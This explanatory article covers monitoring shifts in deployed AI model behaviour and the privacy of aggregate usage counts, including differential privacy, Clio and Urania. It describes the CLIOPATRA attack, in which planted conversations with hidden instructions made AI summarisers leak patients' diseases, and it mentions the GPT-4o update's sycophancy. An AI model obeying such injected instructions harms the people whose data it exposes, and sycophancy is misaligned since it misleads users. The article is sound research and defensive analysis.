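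In the Claude Code incident of spring 2026, Anthropic found one cause by deleting lines from the system prompt and rerunning a broad set of evaluations after each deletion. A line that limited most final responses to 100 words had reduced one score by 3%, though several weeks of internal testing had found no drop. Another fault repeatedly erased Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made this fault hard to reproduce internally, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm it.

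These cases suggest an order for investigating an alarm. The provider can first check whether the grader or the traffic changed. If neither did, it can find the segments where the shift is largest and the hour when it began, and compare both with a log of everything it changed. It can then run the same requests with and without each suspected change.

The last step is complicated by the fact that changes can interact. OpenAI's early assessment was that the sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main score that had been restraining sycophancy. One of these changes was a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A careful investigation adds each change separately to the old version and also removes each one separately from the new version. Both tests are needed because the first misses a fault that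 requires two changes together, and the second misses a fault that either of two changes can cause alone.

### Changes that leave the counts the same

All of these investigations began because somebody noticed something unusual. Stable counts give nobody a reason to investigate, but a model's behaviour can change in several ways without affecting them.

A shift may happen within a category, where counts miss it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared how two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite responded to the same public prompts. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of responses, up from 0.7%, and mathematical typesetting in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. A provider that counted only answers, refusals and tool calls would record all of these responses as answers and miss the change. Missing a change in table use is harmless,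 but the same counts would also miss new factual errors, which can do harm. In an example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor named the howler monkey.

The behaviour may also have no category, as with goblins before November 2025 and sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's trial of that update tracked ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses, so sycophancy may have improved these measures instead of exposing the problem.

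Finally, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points, but 11.0% of the questions showed what the study classes as reliable improvement and 10.3% showed reliable deterioration. The newer model improved in economics, law and psychology and got worse in physics. An update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 raised accuracy by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of questions improving and 12.7% deteriorating, and the subject that got worse was law.

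Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the study applies one margin of error to every question, but answers vary most on questions that a model gets right about half the time. Still, for at least half of the changed Llama questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by five or more. Chance alone would produce a difference that large for only about 4% of unchanged questions, even among those with the most variable answers. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the proportions may differ for larger models.

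### Identical counts, different decisions

The number of refusals can stay the same while a model changes which requests it refuses. For example, two versions of a model might receive the same 100,000 requests and each refuse 3,000. But the new version has begun to refuse 2,000 ordinary questions about medicines, and it now answers 2,000 questions about dangerous chemicals that the old one refused.

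| | New version refuses | New version answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Old version answers | 2,000 | 95,000 | 97,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The provider's counts contain only the totals, which are identical, so the total variation distance is zero even though the versions treat 4% of requests differently.

Total variation is a lower bound on that percentage, because it is the smallest share of requests that could change category and produce the new totals. More requests can swap categories without affecting the totals. The counts also set an upper limit. Since each version answers 97% of the requests, both must answer at least 94% of them, so they can disagree on at most 6%. For a rare category the limit is small, but the versions can still disagree on every case in it. For example, two versions might each deceive ten users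 in 100,000, but on entirely different requests.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating deployed AI systems, recommend measuring the disagreement directly:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a request and $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ chooses for it, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. In the example, $D$ is 4%. Abbas and colleagues point out that a value above zero may reflect better decisions, but it still identifies the requests that need inspection. They also note that $D$ cannot detect a change in content when the outcome stays the same, so it would miss the tables and the howler monkey. The paper proposes the measure but does not test it on a real system.

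The provider has to choose its paired measure carefully, because the usual test for paired yes-or-no data, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks only whether the totals differ. If $b$ requests changed from refused to answered and $c$ changed the other way, the statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$. In the example, $b$ and $c$ are both 2,000, so the statistic is zero even though 4,000 requests changed. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a study of revisions to prompts, therefore reports *churn*, the extent of change in both directions, separately from the net change in accuracy.

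Disagreement also occurs without any change of version, because model output is partly random. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked models to score a piece of pseudo-science. One version of GPT-5.1 refused in 6 of 20 runs, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. If a model refuses a request 30% of the time, two independent runs will disagree $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time. GPT-5.2 refused in none of its 20 runs. If one model refuses 30% of the time and another never refuses, their runs will disagree 30% of the time, which is less than the 42% between two runs of the first model.

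To allow for this, the provider can run each version twice on every request and subtract the average disagreement within versions from the disagreement between them:

$$D_{\text{old,new}} - \tfrac12\left(D_{\text{old,old}} + D_{\text{new,new}}\right) = \text{average of } (r_x - s_x)^2$$

For a yes-or-no category, $r_x$ and $s_x$ are the two versions' chances of refusing request $x$. The result is zero only if the two chances are equal for every request. In the pseudo-science example, the result is $0.30 - 0.21 = 0.09$, the square of the 30-point difference. In the table, if each version always repeats its own decision on a given request, there is no disagreement within a version to subtract, and the result stays at 4%. The subtraction also removes the effect of random grader errors, but not the effect of errors that depend on a version's style.

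Identifying the individual requests that changed takes more runs. When Cacioli compared one answer per question from each Llama version, a quarter of the apparent changes were not reliable, and the comparison missed 42% of the reliable ones. Three runs per question would have been enough for fairly stable results in that study.

### Finding what nobody counted

The simplest remedy is to use finer categories. Counting refusals separately for medicines and chemicals would reveal both halves of the change in the example, and counting physics answers separately would reveal Llama's loss. But the provider has to guess the right division in advance, and each new division makes the counts smaller and adds more tests.

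A paired comparison on replayed conversations or standing prompts does not depend on dividing the requests correctly. Machines must process the text, but the provider can then keep only the table of paired outcomes, which contains no conversation text. Predicting which requests a new version will handle worse might take less work. Sheng and Lu tested this on several pairs of small open models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates. Confidence was the most useful on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code.

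Other methods search for differences that have no category yet. Kempf and colleagues found the extra tables this way. An AI model read 1,000 pairs of responses and described how the responses in each pair differed. A program grouped similar descriptions, and an AI model summarised each group as a single claim, such as "one version uses more tables". A judge then checked the claims on 500 other prompts. Williams and colleagues audited replayed conversations for a similar purpose.

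Searching through responses for differences can produce false discoveries. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) guard against this by using one set of prompts to propose differences and another to test them. One AI model typically reads 20 pairs of responses and describes a difference between them. Another scores how well each new response fits that description, without being told which model wrote it. The method keeps only differences that pass a significance test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

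To test the search, Pope and colleagues secretly gave a Gemini model one of 36 personalities through its instructions, with four runs for each personality. The search described the right personality in every run, though on average only 65% of the groups of prompts revealed it. However, personalities that affect most responses are easy to detect. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model that its makers had trained to assume that the user was a woman. Their methods missed the assumption because it was relevant to few of the prompts. A search this small would also miss most rare behaviours.

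Once a search has found a difference, the provider can add it to the fixed list and count it. A simple text search is enough to count goblins or tables. For subtler behaviours, people may need to read examples before they can write a good definition. The obvious source is conversations from users who have agreed to have them read. Those users may not encounter the same faults as everyone else, so the examples are better for defining a category than for estimating its rate.

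User reports don't depend on predefined categories, and they played a part in every investigation described here. Complaints about overfamiliarity led OpenAI to count verbal tics. In the Claude Code incident, Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find the faults because people used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples. But in both of Anthropic's incidents, early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual level of complaint. People also report only what they notice and dislike.

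OpenAI has also tried using signs of dissatisfaction that users do not formally report. AI judges examine conversations in which the user's mood worsens and explain what went wrong. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's published rules for model behaviour, and users apparently could not perceive some of the problems the judges found. This method can uncover faults that nobody thought to define, but it requires AI models to read a very large number of conversations. It is also likely to miss some cases of sycophancy, since a user who enjoys the flattery may leave in a better mood.

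## How much privacy aggregate counts give

A provider that keeps only category counts cannot use most methods of explaining a shift, because they need the text of some conversations. However, it also holds far less information about each user. How much privacy this gives depends on how finely the provider divides the counts, how often it releases them and what an observer already knows.

### Less information than text without names

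Removing names from conversations still leaves a good deal of information about the people who wrote them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, and asked Llama 3.3 to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. The model's weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of the information about country and gender.

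The figure for country may overstate what writing style and topics alone reveal, because place names may have been left in the text. The study's introduction describes removing named entities such as places, but according to its methods section, the program that finds them was used only to measure how much people disclose. The model also erred systematically, misclassifying half of the women as men and identifying nobody aged 45 or over correctly, so for some users the risk is a wrong guess rather than an accurate one.

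A category count contains none of the wording the model relied on. When a refusal adds one to a total of 20,000, nobody can work out the user's phrasing or country from the total. Even before counting, a label from a list of 20 can distinguish only 20 possibilities.

The provider loses much of this advantage if it stores a row of labels for each conversation, as Microsoft's ProxyDrift does. Such rows are individual records rather than aggregates, even though they contain no text from the conversation. Twenty yes-or-no labels allow about a million combinations, so an unusual combination may belong to only one conversation. Someone who knows a few of the labels could find that row and read the others.

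### Small groups and differencing

True aggregates can also reveal something about one person. Suppose a provider counts conversations by language and product, and only three people used its programming tool in Icelandic last week. If all three had conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts, anyone who sees the counts and knows that a colleague was one of the three learns that the colleague had such a conversation.

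A larger group does not protect its members' privacy if they all have the same label. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. A company surveys a team about its culture on a scale from 1 to 5 and tells the manager only how many people chose each answer. If the whole team took part and nobody chose more than 3, the manager knows that every member is critical of the culture.

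*Differencing* compares two counts whose groups differ by one person. Suppose each of a company's 41 employees has one conversation with an assistant, and the provider reports the following counts.

| Group | Employees | Conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 41 | 6 |
| Employees who joined more than a month ago | 40 | 5 |

Anyone who knows which employee is new can subtract one row from the other and learn that that employee's conversation was in the category. A rule against reporting on fewer than 25 people would not prevent this, because both groups are larger than that.

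Monitoring systems are especially prone to differencing because they repeatedly release similar counts. If a provider recalculates last month's counts after a user deletes an account, comparing the old and new figures reveals that user's categories. Hiding small counts may not protect users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The one remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the system hides that count. Anthropic treats such an inference as a privacy harm only if it exposes an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

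### Differential privacy for a table of counts

Differential privacy makes differencing unreliable by adding random noise to each count. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, state the standard definition:

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E] + \delta$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two sets of conversations that are identical except for one extra conversation in one of them. $M$ is the program that produces the noisy result, and $E$ is any set of possible results. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much the extra conversation can change the probability of a result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, which can be zero for simple counts. With a budget of 1, one conversation can make a result at most $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely. With a budget of 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 times.

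If each conversation adds one to a single count, the program can meet this definition by adding separate random noise to each count. The noise is a whole number $z$, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. It is zero 46% of the time and from −3 to 3 about 97% of the time.

In the example, noise might change the counts of 6 and 5 to 5 and 7, so the difference between them would not prove whether the new employee is in the sensitive category. Suppose an observer knows every other employee's category and thinks there is a 50% chance that the new employee is in the sensitive one. With a privacy budget of 1, the noisy count can raise that probability to at most 73%. With a budget of 5, it could raise it to 99%, so the noise would give hardly any protection.

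The next table compares the noise at a budget of 1 with the chance variation in a count of refusals when the true rate is 2%. The last three columns give standard deviations.

| Responses | Expected refusals | Chance variation | Noise to protect one conversation | Noise to protect a user with 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 140 | 1.4 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 1.4 | 71 |
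| 200 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 71 |

The noise added to protect a single conversation has almost no effect on a count from a million responses. In a segment of 200, it adds nearly half again to the count's chance variance.

But most people have more than one conversation. If the budget is 1 for each conversation, someone with 50 conversations has a total budget of 50, so their conversations could make a result up to $e^{50}$ times as likely. To give each user a budget of 1 instead, the program has to multiply the noise by 50, because all 50 conversations might fall into the same category. That much noise makes a count for 200 responses useless, though a count for a million is still usable.

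Repeated releases require even more noise. Each conversation appears in only one week's counts, but a regular user appears in all of them. Under the simplest accounting rule, the weekly privacy budgets add up, so a budget of 1 per week becomes 52 over a year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the provider would have to multiply the weekly noise by 52, giving a standard deviation of about 3,700 for users with up to 50 conversations a week. Even with a million responses, this would hide a rise in refusals from 2% to 2.5%. More refined accounting reduces the noise in exchange for a small $\delta$, but frequent releases still require more noise than occasional ones.

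Dividing the traffic into separate segments uses no extra privacy budget if each person appears in only one segment, although each segment receives its own noise. Overlapping counts use more. If a conversation can have any combination of 20 yes-or-no labels, it can affect 20 counts at once, so each count needs 20 times the noise.

The added noise most obscures the counts that help explain a change. In an earlier example, a fault doubled the refusal rate from 3% to 6% in 0.8% of traffic. With a million responses in each period, refusals in that segment would rise from 240 to 480. Without noise, this increase is about nine times its standard error. With enough noise to protect users who have 50 conversations, it is only 2.3 times, too little to stand out among hundreds of segments. The overall refusal count wouldn't reveal the fault either, because an increase of 240 is only about one standard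 error at that level, even without noise.

The provider can reduce the noise by limiting how many conversations it counts from each user. A limit of five needs a tenth of the noise that a limit of 50 does, but it gives heavy users less influence on the rate, so the measured rate would be too low if those users are refused more often. Cheu and colleagues at Google choose such limits automatically, at about the 83rd percentile of what people contribute.

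Even the choice of limit can leak information. For example, an operator could mix one person's upload with 99 fabricated ones, so that the 83rd percentile depends on whether the person belongs to an embarrassing group. If the program set the limit using the exact percentile, the limit would reveal whether the person belongs to the group. Google's system therefore calculates the percentile with differential privacy as well.

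A provider can also run its own tests on exact counts and add noise only to the counts it publishes. This preserves its ability to detect changes, but its staff can still use differencing, so users have to rely on internal rules to protect them from staff. A claim of differential privacy therefore means little unless the provider states the privacy budget, whether the guarantee covers a conversation or a user, what period it covers, and whom it protects against. NIST has published guidelines for evaluating such claims, partly because software vendors may promise that identifying anyone is impossible.

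### Three systems compared

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, has no formal privacy guarantee. A small AI model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user wants, with instructions to omit private information. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar ones, and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again with instructions to omit private details. Finally, an AI auditor rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that score 1 or 2.

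Anthropic explained in 2024 that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to such rich descriptions, so it used several imperfect layers of privacy protection and tested the result. An AI checked the final groups from an analysis of 5,000 conversations and found no private information. The system can also produce ordinary category counts by tallying answers to multiple-choice questions.

These protections apply when Anthropic uses the system for research. In safety work, staff can trace the results to individual accounts, though according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, only a small number of authorised people can see those results.

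Google's Urania applies a similar idea but adds noise at each step that uses information from the conversations as a group. It finds the centres of the groups with a differentially private method and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It then adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. For each conversation sampled from a remaining group, an AI model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model writes each group's description from these keywords alone. The description can't weaken the privacy guarantee, because processing a noisy result reveals nothing further about the original data.

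This protection reduces detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania's descriptions covered 72% of the copy's topics. At the strongest, they covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The privacy budgets for all the steps add up to about 17 at the weakest setting and 5 at the strongest, so even the strongest is fairly permissive. An AI judge chose Urania's descriptions over the copy's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it gave both very low scores for how well they summarised the conversations.

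Google has since used Urania with a far smaller privacy budget. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups and asked 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to remove an object. They published the share of yes answers for each group with at least 50 conversations. The result is close to a table of category rates by segment, although nearly all the questions concern the user's request. One of the few that might reflect the model's performance asks whether the user discarded an image and repeated nearly the same prompt.

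The whole study used a privacy budget of at most 0.04 per conversation. Applied directly to one count, that budget would require noise with a standard deviation of about 35, enough to obscure a group of 50. Random sampling probably made the small budget possible, because each conversation has extra protection when an observer cannot tell which ones are in the sample. For example, a calculation with a budget of 1 on a secret random sample of 2.4% of conversations has an effective budget of about 0.04 for each conversation in the full collection. Even so, the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their prompts. Because the budget applies to each conversation, someone with 50 conversations in the collection would have a budget of up to 2.

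Urania's guarantee covers only what it releases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address the risks of collecting the conversations in one place. Google's system for analysing Recorder transcripts addresses part of these risks by running the AI model and the counting program in a trusted execution environment, the sealed hardware described earlier.

A phone uploads a transcript only if a public log contains both the rules for using the transcript and the software of the key service, which controls decryption. The key service also records how much of the privacy budget the programs have used and stores this record with the decryption keys, so an operator that tried to erase the record and start a new budget would lose access to the data. The AI model handles one transcript at a time and resets after each, so text in one upload cannot influence the label of another.

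| | Clio | Urania | Google's sealed analytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the system | Written descriptions and exact tallies | Descriptions based on noisy keyword counts, and noisy tallies | Noisy tallies |
| Mathematical limit | None | Per conversation | Per upload |
| Can outsiders verify the software? | No | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | AI models may fail to remove private details | Rare topics disappear, and active users have less protection | Side channels, such as processing time, may leak data |

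Google plans to let the sealed system group a person's uploads over a chosen period, so that the guarantee could cover, for example, one user for one week. It also plans to run private clustering like Urania's inside the sealed hardware. The sealed system is already suitable for monitoring a model with fixed categories, if the provider can accept the noise.

### The CLIOPATRA attack on Clio

Clio's minimum group sizes assume that each group contains many real people. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker can defeat this safeguard by planting conversations. Kairouz also worked on Urania and Google's sealed system, and so has a stake in alternatives to Clio.

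Researchers tested the attack on a local copy of Clio, built from its published description, rather than on the live service. The copy analysed real conversations from the public WildChat collection and invented conversations about patients who each had one of 47 diseases. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease by planting conversations that resembled the patient's. Clio often grouped the planted conversations with the patient's, which made the group appear large enough to report. Hidden instructions in the planted text led the AI models to include the patient's details in the group's description.

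In the most vulnerable setup, which used Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker extracted a disease in 65% of cases and was right in 98% of those. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed the instructions, the attacker extracted a disease in 17% of cases and was always right. In the remaining cases, the attacker could only guess from the known facts. Guessing alone was right for 22% of all patients.

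The AI auditor did not help. In a related test, Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave the top privacy score to more than half of them, often on the grounds that they contained no names or places. Clio's first layer had also failed, before the planted conversations played any part. The small Claude model was supposed to leave private information out of its summaries, but they included the disease for 49% of the patients.

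The attack became less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of patients among 1,000 other conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Real studies are larger. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes three studies by outside groups, each covering about 250,000 conversations. A 2% success rate would still be serious for the people affected, because an attacker who extracts a disease can be nearly certain it is correct.

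### Anthropic's response and the dispute over the audit

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether an attacker could carry it out in practice. It said it was exploring better filters for private information and tighter limits on access. In August 2026, it published its privacy threat model and the results of an outside audit. For the audit, a team at Imperial College London had two weeks to examine the descriptions from the three studies, with \$1,000 of Claude credits and the offer of more. The team identified no users, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

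Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so would be far too difficult for the likely reward. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what questions the study was meant to answer. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample and get past automated and human review.

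Random sampling is a considerable obstacle to an attacker who plants conversations. If a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, or one in 400, the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 to get 49 into the sample. Each of the target's conversations would still have only a one-in-400 chance of being sampled, however many the attacker planted. Raising the minimum group size tenfold would require about ten times as many planted conversations.

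Annamalai and colleagues reply that neither the audit nor the threat model rules out their attack. They argue that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design and timing in advance, so they have both the means and a motive to plant conversations. They also cite reports that malicious actors routinely send large numbers of conversations to Claude. Anthropic's threat model covers malicious researchers, but mainly those who design a study to extract private information. Anthropic guards against this by reviewing each design and trying it on public conversations first, which would not stop someone from planting conversations later.

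The audit could not settle whether planting is practical, because the Imperial team examined results from finished studies and could not plant anything. It is good evidence that those descriptions do not expose people to a reader who has planted nothing, even a skilled one. An attack on a test version of the full system, with realistic sampling and human review, would show whether planting is practical. The test should also include attackers who would accept any victim, since the low chance of sampling one particular person does not stop them.

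### Why fixed counts are less exposed

Free-text descriptions are vulnerable because an AI model can write anything in them, including a disease or a password. In another test, Annamalai and colleagues extracted secret access codes from 56% of invented programming conversations. Counts of fixed labels cannot contain such details. Hidden instructions may cause the classifier to choose the wrong label, but that label still comes from the list. If the classifier handles each conversation separately, a planted conversation cannot change anyone else's label.

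Fixed categories are also better for measuring change. Anthropic warns that two runs of its system on the same data will produce different groups, so differences in group size between runs may be random. It recommends fixed categories for estimating how common something is, and written descriptions for understanding what each category contains. Descriptions are therefore more useful for occasional searches for unknown problems than for daily monitoring.

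An attacker who uses differencing can still benefit from planting accounts. Suppose a provider reports only on segments with at least 100 users, and one real user asks medical questions in Icelandic. The attacker creates 99 accounts that ask harmless medical questions in Icelandic and records that the model answers every question. If the provider then reports one refusal among 100 users, the attacker knows that the real user received it. Annamalai and colleagues argue that OpenAI's method for studying ChatGPT use could be open to this kind of attack, though they did not test it on OpenAI's system. OpenAI assigns labels from fixed lists, some with hundreds of options, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users.

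Unlike minimum sizes, differential privacy protects against this, because its limit on what an attacker can learn holds even if the attacker controls every other account. With a budget of 1, the provider might report zero, one or two refusals whether or not the real user received one. The budget still has to be small. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with a budget of 50, between 58% and 100% of the diseases they extracted were correct, depending on the AI models. With a budget of 25, between 15% and 51% were correct. They chose these large budgets for comparison with Clio and warn that neither budget would normally give adequate protection.

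### Counts under European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, aggregates are not automatically anonymous. If someone could use a technique such as differencing to learn about an individual, the counts may relate to that person and be personal data. In one example, a table of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode reveals a patient's diagnosis to someone who knows those three facts and that the patient is included.

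The guidelines set three tests for anonymous data. The data must not contain a combination of attributes unique to one person, match records about the same person elsewhere, or support a specific and meaningful inference about an individual. If data fails a test, further analysis may still show that it is anonymous. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it does not have to be zero.

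One way to check for inferences about a person is to produce the results with and without their records and see whether the inference depends on them. Differential privacy limits how much the results can differ between these two cases, but the draft sets no acceptable value for the privacy budget.

Whether counts are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. A table may be anonymous for an outside researcher but not for a provider that still has the conversations and can look up whose were counted. Deleting the conversations makes this harder. It can also strengthen the provider's legal case for having processed them, because the EDPB says that immediate anonymisation and deletion count in a company's favour when it relies on its "legitimate interest" in using the data.

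Data protection law still applies to how counts are produced, even if a provider keeps only anonymous totals, such as the number of refusals. A classifier that reads identifiable users' conversations processes personal data, so the provider needs a legal basis for it. Health information and other sensitive data also require a specific exemption. The provider must tell users that it processes their data to produce anonymous results, and it must not call data anonymous if people are still identifiable.

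These rules may change. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines, which update an opinion from 2014, were open for public comment until October 30, 2026. The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) notes that the EU was also discussing changes to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus package, and that those talks had touched on the definition of personal data.
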